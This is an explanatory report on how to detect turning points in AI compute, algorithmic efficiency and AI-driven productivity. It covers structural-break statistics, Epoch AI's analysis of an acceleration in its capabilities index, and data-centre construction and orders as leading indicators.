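# Leading indicators of turning points in AI compute, algorithmic efficiency and AI-driven productivity

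## What counts as a turning point, and what a leading indicator has to do

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence extend a few growth trends. The computing power available for AI ("compute") multiplies every year, the methods that turn compute into capable models keep improving, and economists are looking for the effect on output per hour of work. These forecasts go wrong at a turning point, which is a lasting change in a series' growth rate, upward or downward. A series that used to triple every year and now doubles has passed a turning point, even though it is still growing fast. A leading indicator is a measurement that usually changes before the series being forecast does.

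People have long extrapolated technological trends and missed their turning points. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He came to expect "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. They also describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's picture of growth, in which each technology levels off in an S-curve while its successor takes over, so the total keeps rising. Whether or not Kurzweil is right about the total, anyone who identifies a turning point has to specify which series is turning.

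### The three series

Compute is the best measured of the three. The main public record is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where a chip's value is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It gives an estimate for each calendar quarter, and most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The sum of these estimates approximates the compute stock, which is all the AI capacity installed at a given time, although it includes chips that are ready for installation and may not be running yet. Training compute is a separate measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The data come one model at a time, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, training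 compute has grown 5× a year at the frontier since 2020.

The choice of unit can substantially change measured growth. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one year's growth in 8-bit compute at 2.6× and growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6×. The second figure is higher because it also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of AI performance needs; it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. Nobody publishes it on a schedule. Researchers infer it from models' test scores, training compute and release dates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on one capability scale and then used the relation

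C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that a proportional increase in compute buys, and b the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that is about 6× a year. But k rests on three families of Llama models, and across those families the answer runs from 1× to 50×.

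Other estimates don't reduce this uncertainty much. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and counts better training data as part of the gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year by fitting a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. A slowdown from 10× to 5× a year would be very large, but both rates are well within Ho's interval.

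Forecasters therefore often track capability itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model and updates the index as new models appear. The ECI mixes the effects of F and b, because C in the equation above rises when either one does.

AI-driven productivity, the part of growth in output per hour that is due to the use of AI, has no official series. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage change in output per hour every quarter and, once a year, total factor productivity, which is the output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Economists have to estimate AI's share of either. Even the output figures are disputed. Epoch AI argued in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026) that the official figures understate US growth.

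### Growth on a logarithmic scale

OpenAI's computing capacity shows why people plot these series on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew 3.7× in the first year and 4.4× in the second. An ordinary chart shows these as increases of 283,000 and 1.3 million, which makes growth seem to accelerate much more than it did. A logarithmic chart gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the three points (5.0, 5.6 and 6.2 in powers of ten) lie close to a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. For example, a slope of 0.40 powers of ten a year means growth of 2.5× a year, or a doubling every nine months.

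A turning point is a change in the slope of the trend line. The ECI doesn't need to be put on a log scale, because capability scores of this kind rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Its slope is measured in points per year.

### Four events that look alike

Take a stock that doubles every year, and let something happen to it after year 2.

| Event | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Yearly multiple after year 2 |
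|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2 |
| One-off jump in level | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 3 once, then 2 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 900 | 1,350 | 1.5 |
| Plateau in yearly additions | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 |
| Actual fall | 100 | 200 | 400 | 360 | 320 | 280 | Below 1 |

The jump is not a turning point, because growth is the same after it as before, but the other three are. The change of slope and the plateau are both at 600 in year 3. They differ by about 12% in year 4, which is small compared with the error on most chip estimates, but they differ greatly by year 10.

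A one-time jump can also look like steady growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measures (in logarithms, at 2023 compute levels) to the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gain from that switch grows with scale: 6.3× at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26× at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. As laboratories trained larger models each year, this one invention would have looked like years of smooth progress. The exact share is uncertain because the experiments stop at 10<sup>18</sup> operations and the frontier estimate extrapolates five powers of ten beyond them. If the pattern holds, however, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth of measured efficiency.

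The clearest change of slope so far is in new compute. Quarterly additions grew roughly 6× a year in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, appear in the accounts.

Additions have not plateaued yet. If they did, the stock of compute would keep growing for years on flat spending, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, and headlines about record capacity would continue long after the turning point. Training compute does sometimes fall from one model to the next. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. That was one company's choice about one model,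 so it is weak evidence about the whole industry.

Some series also rise in steps. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI lists a record of 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and the next record, 200,000, in February 2025. In January, the series would have shown no growth for four months.

### Leading, coincident and lagging

The vocabulary of indicators comes from the study of business cycles, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, standardised in the early 20th century, according to The Conference Board's *What Are Business Cycles*. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, an encyclopedia entry, defines leading indicators as those that generally turn before the peaks and troughs that an NBER committee designates, coincident indicators as those that turn at about the same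 time, and lagging indicators as those that turn after. According to *Leading Economic Indicators*, lecture notes from the University at Albany, leading indicators are for forecasting, coincident indicators show that a turning point has arrived, and lagging indicators confirm it.

Whether an indicator is leading, coincident or lagging depends on the target, so the target has to be chosen first. Chip deliveries, for example, lag chip orders, roughly coincide with growth in the compute stock and lead whatever models the chips will train. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* uses an index of coincident indicators as the target, and the organisation advises watching groups of series because no single one fully qualifies.

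Turning points are harder to forecast in AI than in the business cycle, for two reasons. First, a recession is a fall in the level of activity, but the AI series have mostly kept rising, so forecasters have to predict changes in growth instead. Growth is harder to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. Second, no committee dates AI's turning points afterwards, as one does for recessions.

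A signal occurs when an indicator crosses a threshold that the forecaster chose in advance. Suppose the rule is that two straight quarters of falling construction starts predict slower compute growth within 24 months. If the slowdown begins 15 months after the signal, the signal is a hit with a 15-month lead. If no slowdown begins within 24 months, the signal is a false alarm. The forecaster has to fix this period in advance, because any warning comes true if the forecaster waits long enough. Publication delay also shortens the lead, so figures published three months late would give 12 months of warning instead of 15.

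One reason to trust an indicator is a record of past hits. The Conference Board can compare its leading index with US recessions back to 1959. Epoch AI's chip data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most other designers, and there has been only one clear slowdown in the growth of additions in that time, so even an indicator that caught it would have very little evidence behind it. Simulation can partly substitute for a longer record. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for spotting accelerations already under way, it raised the alarm in 38% of simulated cases where none had occurred.

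The other reason to treat an indicator as leading is a mechanism that places it earlier in a causal chain. For AI, we have to rely mostly on such mechanisms.

### The chain from contracts to productivity

The chain starts with contracts and financing. Equipment orders may follow within weeks, or more than a year later because large agreements phase in capacity over several years. Lenders can prevent contracts from leading to orders by refusing credit. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, further growth in spending depends on borrowing or savings.

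A reasonable estimate of the time from order to delivery is several months to a year, though supply bottlenecks can lengthen it. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies. Construction happens at the same time and takes about two years for a gigawatt-scale site, if the site gets its permits and a grid connection.

Delivered chips then have to be powered up before they can be used. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that this step took about three months, and by the end of that year it reported "within weeks". Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

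Training and experiments take up the new capacity over the following months, unless the owner uses it to serve customers. A slowdown in world chip sales could take years to reach the leading laboratories, because they can keep growing by using a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used only 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share takes about two and a half years to double.

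A finished training run produces a measured gain in model capability within weeks or months, if the run worked and the company releases the model. Algorithmic efficiency starts to matter at this stage, and improving it doesn't require new buildings.

Adoption can follow capability quickly. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints whose authors acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Adoption can also stall, because a model with a high score may not do useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and none met its standard for an employee.

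The last link, from adoption to measured productivity, is the least certain and probably takes years. Firms have to reorganise around the tools, and statistical agencies have to measure the changes. A contract signed today for a new gigawatt site is unlikely to show up in productivity figures within three years.

Adoption comes near the end of the chain, but it can also be a leading indicator for contracts at the start. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google.

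### Slowdown and acceleration give different warnings

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. For example, shortages of data or energy could slow it, while AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

One broken link is enough to slow compute, so warnings of a slowdown come from financing, orders and construction. A lasting acceleration in compute needs all of those links to expand, and the two-year build time limits how soon that can happen. Algorithmic progress could accelerate much faster, and the signals to watch for are inside the laboratories. One candidate is the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, which was doubling roughly every month in October 2026, though this is an input to research and doesn't directly measure the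 results.

Both kinds of turn can be under way at once. Growth in new compute dropped from about 6× a year to 2.5× after 2023. But the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A forecaster who took the slower growth in chip sales as a warning about capability would have raised a false alarm.

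## How to test whether a trend has broken

The gap between 6 and 14 ECI points a year is large enough to see on a chart, but most turning points will be smaller, and a forecaster who judges by eye will find breaks in pure noise. The standard test is to fit one straight line to the series, then two, and to prefer two only if they fit much better.

### One line against two

An analyst has to choose the series and its scale before testing for a break, because trying six versions of a series and reporting the one with the clearest bend biases the result. The series might be the logarithm of quarterly additions for chips, or the ECI scores of models that set a record on release for capability.

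The next step is to fit a single line by least squares. This means choosing the intercept and slope that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Then fit two lines that meet at a break date:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time, τ is the break date, b is the slope before it and b + c is the slope after it. A computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the lowest RSS.

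Two lines can never fit worse than one, because setting c to zero gives the single line back. So a lower RSS is not evidence of a break by itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each extra parameter:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of observations and k the number of parameters the model estimates. The model with the lower BIC is the better one. A single line has two parameters and the bent line has four (a, b, c and τ). With 17 observations each parameter costs ln 17, or about 2.8, so the bend has to lower the first term by more than 5.7 to pay for itself. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges only 2 per parameter, so it accepts breaks more easily.

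Finally, the break should still appear after changes that should matter little, such as using a different start date, using another reasonable scale or dropping a few observations. If it disappears when one model is removed from the sample, it was mostly due to that model.

### Why a date chosen from the data needs more evidence

Sometimes a forecaster has a date in mind before seeing the data, such as the day an export ban took effect. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this case in 1960. It compares the RSS without a break (RSS₀) with the RSS when the coefficients may differ on either side of the date (RSS₁). *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025), which looks for breaks in cryptocurrency data, gives the statistic as

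F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(T − 2q)]

where q is the number of coefficients that may change and T the number of observations. A large F means that the break removes a lot of error for each coefficient it adds.

If the forecaster instead searches for the date with the largest F, the usual threshold is too low. When there is no break, testing 20 unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false break. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but the problem is still serious. Donald Andrews studied this maximum, the "sup-F" or "sup-Wald" statistic, in 1993. For one changing coefficient in a large sample, the 5% threshold is about 3.8 for a date fixed beforehand and almost 9 for a date found by searching the middle 70% of the sample.

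The search for a break leaves out both ends of the data because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes this trimming as a choice for the user, and 15% at each end is common. At that setting, a forecaster with four years of data can't use the test to place a break in the most recent seven months.

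In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. The analyst tests no break against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping when another break doesn't improve the fit enough. Each test adds a chance of error, so Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, suggest a 1% significance level for each test when allowing up to five breaks. A test for one break can miss two breaks in opposite directions because they offset each other, so *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) recommends starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no break with any number up to a limit.

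The published thresholds assume large samples and explanatory variables whose statistical properties stay the same over time. AI series are short, and their explanatory variable is usually the date. Boldea and Hall advise computing thresholds by bootstrap, even where tables exist. This method fits a single line to the data, flips the signs of the residuals at random and adds them back to the line. The resulting artificial series has no break by construction, and the method records the largest F found in it. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, the threshold for this dataset is the value that only the top 5% of these F values exceed.

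### Watching for a break as it happens

The methods described so far date a break after it happens, using data from both sides of it. A forecaster who wants early warning has to decide each quarter whether the latest observations still fit the old trend. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) traces tests for this to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, which led to the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test.

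A simple CUSUM test for a slowdown subtracts a small allowance for noise from each shortfall against the old trend, adds up the results, and resets to zero whenever the total goes negative. For example, suppose an index that used to rise 14 points a year now rises 7, with noise of 1.2 points, and the test uses an allowance of 0.6 and an alarm threshold of 6. Ignoring noise, the shortfalls after one, two and three quarters are 1.75, 3.5 and 5.25 points. The running total goes from 1.15 to 4.05 to 8.7, so the alarm sounds in the third quarter.

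With continuous monitoring, every new reading is another chance for a false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. A CUSUM also gives only a rough date for a break, so it makes sense to use one to notice a possible break and a sup-F test to date it later.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record ECI score of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 13 August, when the trend line stood at 164.5. The record was then two points below the trend line, but the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter extended down to 161.2, so the shortfall was within the normal scatter.

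### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI first tested the ECI for a break with data up to December 2025. It relaxed its usual data requirements to include models from before 2023, which gave 149 models going back to December 2021. Only 17 of them had set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the bend in the line, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

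The BIC was 50.4 for the single line and 47.0 for the bent one, which Epoch AI converts into odds of 5.7 to 1 for the bend. The AIC gave odds of 13.5 to 1. Epoch AI then resampled the frontier points with replacement 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages measure how much the result depends on particular models, not the probability that a break occurred.

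Resampling also gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the old slope, 13 to 18 for the new one and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so possible causes span 17 months. The data support an acceleration much better than they support April 2024 as its date.

The evidence for a break is weaker under stricter tests. Epoch AI's AIC values imply that adding the bend reduces the residual sum of squares from about 237 to about 138, which gives an F statistic of about 10. With this few data points, the 5% threshold is 4.6 if the break date was fixed in advance. If the date was chosen by searching the data, the large-sample threshold is almost 9, so the result passes narrowly, but a bootstrap threshold could be above or below the F statistic.

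The BIC result also depends on the size of the penalty for a break date. Boldea and Hall describe a modified BIC that penalizes a break date three times as much as an ordinary coefficient, because the search can choose the date so freely. The bend lowers the first term of the BIC by 9.2. The ordinary penalty for a slope and a date is 5.7, but the modified penalty is 11.3, which makes the single line better by about 2. Statisticians derived the modified penalty for large samples and moderate breaks, so this result doesn't refute Epoch AI's finding, but it does show that 17 points alone can't establish whether the trend broke.

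Other results from the same period agree, though they aren't all independent. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, also found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. Their own alarm required the slope to double, so this break would not have triggered it. Epoch AI also ran its test on the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The test found an acceleration of 40%, but in October 2024.

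### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's first study compared a straight line only with a bent one, though a smooth curve might have fitted better than either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested a smooth curve and used more measures of capability. Its measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code without external tools.

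Epoch AI built each series in four ways. The first used models that set a record on release, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third was a daily series that carried the best score forward until a new record, and the fourth was a variant that drew straight lines between records. The fourth guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, which can happen when a dataset has one point per release.

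It then fitted eight curves to each series, with t as time since the first observation.

| Curve | Form | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | Constant, or a sudden change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
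| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be<sup>ct</sup> | Growth in proportion to size |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI scored each curve on data it hadn't been fitted to, instead of penalising parameters. It fitted the curves to the early part of a series, measured their errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. An overly flexible curve tends to score badly because it follows the noise in the early data and so predicts later data poorly. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, changed which curve scored best.

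The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the broad conclusions held across the four ways of building the series. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study can't establish the current growth rate precisely or whether the change was sudden.

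WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at its restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. The study is therefore weak evidence about work that is harder to check.

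### A bend, or two separate lines

If the reasoning split is right, reasoning models started their own, steeper trend line rather than bending the existing one. The later Epoch AI analysis behind the figures of 14 and 6 points a year fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the lines were 4.7 points apart, equal to almost nine months of progress at the slower rate.

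This jump may explain why the first study found such an early break. A bent line has to be continuous, so it fits a jump in September most closely if it starts to rise before September.

The slower line is also less certain because it depends heavily on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the record hardly moved until February 2024. Without GPT-4, the slope of the other nine models is 10.8 points a year instead of 6, and most of the difference from reasoning models disappears. Leaving it out also skews the comparison, because the long pause really happened. But non-reasoning models improved quickly throughout 2024, which fits an acceleration that began before reasoning models, which then extended it.

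Both readings give ECI growth of 14 to 15 points a year, so the choice between them hardly affects a forecast for next year. It does affect which signs of a turn to watch for. On the two-line reading, the next turn would come with another new kind of model, whose first few scores would be well above the old line. A forecaster could notice those scores much sooner than a change of slope.

### Can the scale itself produce a break?

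Capability has no natural unit, unlike chips or dollars. Ho and colleagues estimate it by assuming that a model with capability C scores σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. They fix the scale by setting α to 1 and D to 0 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI rescales the result to get the ECI.

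Whether a capability trend is a straight line can depend on the shape of σ, the S-curve that relates capability to benchmark scores, but not on the scale's zero or the size of its unit. With the curve Ho and colleagues chose, a rise from 88% to 95% on a benchmark counts as more than twice the gain of a rise from 50% to 60%. A different S-curve could give a different ratio, because it would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Ho and colleagues also convert their capability score, C, to a time horizon, which they estimate as exp(3.69C − 4.58). Steady growth in C is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether AI is accelerating depends on which of the two we call capability.

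Smoothly stretching the measurement scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp corner. If a trend has a corner, it will have one on any smooth scale. I think this is correct but not very helpful here, because smooth curves predicted the data nearly as well as a sudden change did.

Steady progress can look faster if new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones and come to dominate the index. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. METR's tasks could have the same effect, because the easy ones are short software actions and the hard ones are long projects. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate rises by two percentage points on a one-step task, but from 36% to 54% on a task that requires 20 successful steps.

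If this is what happened, agreement between the measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. The ECI and the mathematics index also both include FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. WeirdML shows no acceleration, which is also what we'd expect if the acceleration in the other measures were an artefact of stitching tests together, because WeirdML is a single benchmark.

The ECI method estimates a separate α for each benchmark, which is meant to correct for this. The correction works if enough models have taken both old and new tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible pairs, and they warn that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain. It would be useful to refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before the supposed break, as far as their ceilings allow, and then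 to refit it with a different S-curve.

Including a break in the trend clearly helps to predict the ECI, which is enough for a forecaster who only needs to predict the index, whatever it measures. The claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before also requires equal gains on the index to represent equal improvements in AI, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How long a real break takes to show

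Suppose the slope really has changed. The new slope's standard error, which is its typical estimation error, tells us how soon we could know. For n evenly spaced observations it is

s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

where s is the noise around the line and d the time between observations. Take noise of 1.5 ECI points and quarterly data, so d is 0.25 years. After four quarters the standard error is 1.5 / (0.25 × √5), or 2.7 points a year. A slope change of 7 points a year is then 2.6 standard errors, which is past the usual threshold of two.

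We assumed a noise of 1.5, but we can estimate it from Epoch AI's data. The scatter is 1.16 points around the reasoning line and 2.03 around the non-reasoning line. The first study's bent line implies 3.26, partly because that study includes older models with very uncertain scores. The last column of the table uses three standard errors, roughly the threshold when the break date is found by searching.

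| Noise estimate | Noise (ECI points) | 7-point change after four quarters, in standard errors | Quarters to reach two | Quarters to reach three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1.50 | 2.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Reasoning models, 2024–2026 | 1.16 | 3.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 2.03 | 1.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Bent line, 2021–2025 | 3.26 | 1.2 | 6 | 8 |

The second row is the most relevant to today's frontier, so if the ECI's growth halved or rose by 50%, the change should be visible within about a year. Slowdowns will probably take longer to confirm than accelerations, because a frontier series gains a point only when a model sets a record, and records become rarer when progress slows.

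Simulations by Ho and colleagues support the formula. They typically detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but they used more frequent data and accepted high false-alarm rates (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data). When they made the noise eight times as large, detection took 4.1 times as long. The formula gives a factor of 4, because the number of observations needed grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the noise.

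These delays matter because some companies use accelerating progress as a threshold in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's threshold, which includes a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to automated research. The paper proposes a common threshold of progress at five times the trend for three months, with the ECI as the main measure. At the current trend, that would put the index 14 points above the trend line in one quarter, which would be obvious. A doubling would put it only 3.5 points above the line over the same period. That is about three times the noise, so it could be noticed in time, but the slope alone can't show that automation was the cause.

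A break in the productivity trend is far harder to detect. If quarterly growth, expressed at an annual rate, has noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (a round figure, not an estimate from the official series), the average over n quarters has a standard error of 3/√n. A rise of 1 point in average growth then reaches two standard errors after 36 quarters, or nine years. It would take 16 quarters with noise of 2 points and 64 with noise of 4 points. These figures treat the old average as known exactly. If it were estimated from an equally long earlier period, the 36 quarters would become 72.

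A break in trend shows up sooner in the ECI than in productivity growth. The gap between the ECI's old and new trend lines widens every quarter, whereas a 1-point rise in productivity growth stays 1 point and can be detected only by averaging over time. Economists sometimes use regime-switching models to estimate the probability that the economy is in a high-growth state, but the same noise affects those estimates.

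These figures assume that each quarter's error is independent of the last. If errors persist from one quarter to the next (serial correlation), each new observation adds less information. With a correlation of ρ between neighbouring quarters, the number of quarters needed for an average is multiplied by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.3, the 36 quarters for productivity become 67, and at 0.5 they become 108. The correlation can also be negative, as when a measurement error raises growth in one quarter and lowers it in the next. At ρ = −0.3, about 19 quarters are enough.

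Positive correlation between neighbouring errors raises the standard error of a four-quarter slope by less than 4%, because errors that last that long mostly shift the whole line without tilting it. The increase is larger in longer samples. Among the 13 reasoning models, the estimated correlation is close to zero, but with so few models the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative.

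In the worst case, errors never fade, and each one permanently shifts the level from which the next model starts. Boldea and Hall note that such series are easy to confuse with series that have breaks. If the ECI behaved this way, detecting a 7-point change would take almost six quarters instead of three, based on the same 13 models.

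## Orders, construction and lead times as signals for compute growth

Even with good data, a test on the ECI takes about a year to show that progress has slowed. Compute growth allows earlier warnings because new capacity needs land, electrical equipment, buildings and chips before it can run, and outsiders can observe most of these. If developers start fewer data centres this year, fewer will open in one to three years.

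| Stage | Public data | Approximate time until the chips run |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Permits, utility filings, company announcements | Two to four years, or more |
| Turbines and transformers | Suppliers' order books, quoted delivery times | One to three years |
| Ground-breaking | Satellite images | One to two years for a first building, up to 3.6 for a gigawatt |
| Memory and packaging | Suppliers' accounts, chip designers' purchase commitments | Two to six quarters |
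| Chips | Earnings reports, customs records | One to two quarters |
| Cooling and substations | Satellite images, utility documents | Up to about five months |
| Energised halls | Thermal images, company statements | None |

The times for permits and for memory are the roughest estimates in the table.

### Plans and electrical equipment

No public register lists the data centres that developers plan to build in the United States. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how developers often hide behind holding companies for as long as they can; Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects and data centres, compiles its list from permits, company filings and local news, so the list can grow because Cleanview finds more existing projects as well as because developers start new ones. According to the trade publication Construction Dive,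 planned projects in Cleanview's data rose 203% between March and August 2026, and operating projects rose 124%. Data centres take about two years to build, so the actual number in operation can't have more than doubled in five months, and wider coverage probably explains most of the increase.

Many planned data center projects are delayed or never built. Nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW of capacity, were originally due to open in 2026. By April, SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) put the likely total at around 200 projects and 10 GW. The gap is wider for the gas turbines and other generators that developers want to install on site. Cleanview has identified roughly 90 GW of these, of which 2.2% is operating and 1.2% is under construction. Planned capacity could therefore fall substantially without affecting what gets built.

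Orders for electrical equipment are better evidence, because a data centre can't open without it. A director at the developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that such equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive, and that a finished building has to wait for it. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, gives 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear and 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers. But a problem at a factory can lengthen delivery times just as more orders can.

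The grid connection can be the slowest part of a data centre project. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building and, citing the property firm JLL, an average of four years for power. Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, as at least three of the seven sites in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, will do with gas plants (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). The queue could therefore shorten because developers have found power elsewhere, even if their demand has not fallen.

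### From ground-breaking to running chips

Satellite images are useful for checking what companies announce. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Fermi America, which raised $746 million to build what it said would be the world's largest data centre, claimed on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) found that Fermi hadn't begun its first buildings.

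Trackers also disagree about what counts as the start of construction. Epoch AI dates the start at Stargate's Michigan site to the fourth quarter of 2025, because it counts land clearing. Cleanview waits for foundations and steel, so it dates the start of the first building there to May 2026. A forecaster who switched between the two sources could mistake this difference in definition for a change in trend.

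Construction can also stop and later resume. Aterio's *Microsoft Restarts 810 MW North Carolina Data Center Build After Seven-Month Pause* reports that work resumed at three Microsoft campuses in North Carolina after stopping for about seven months.

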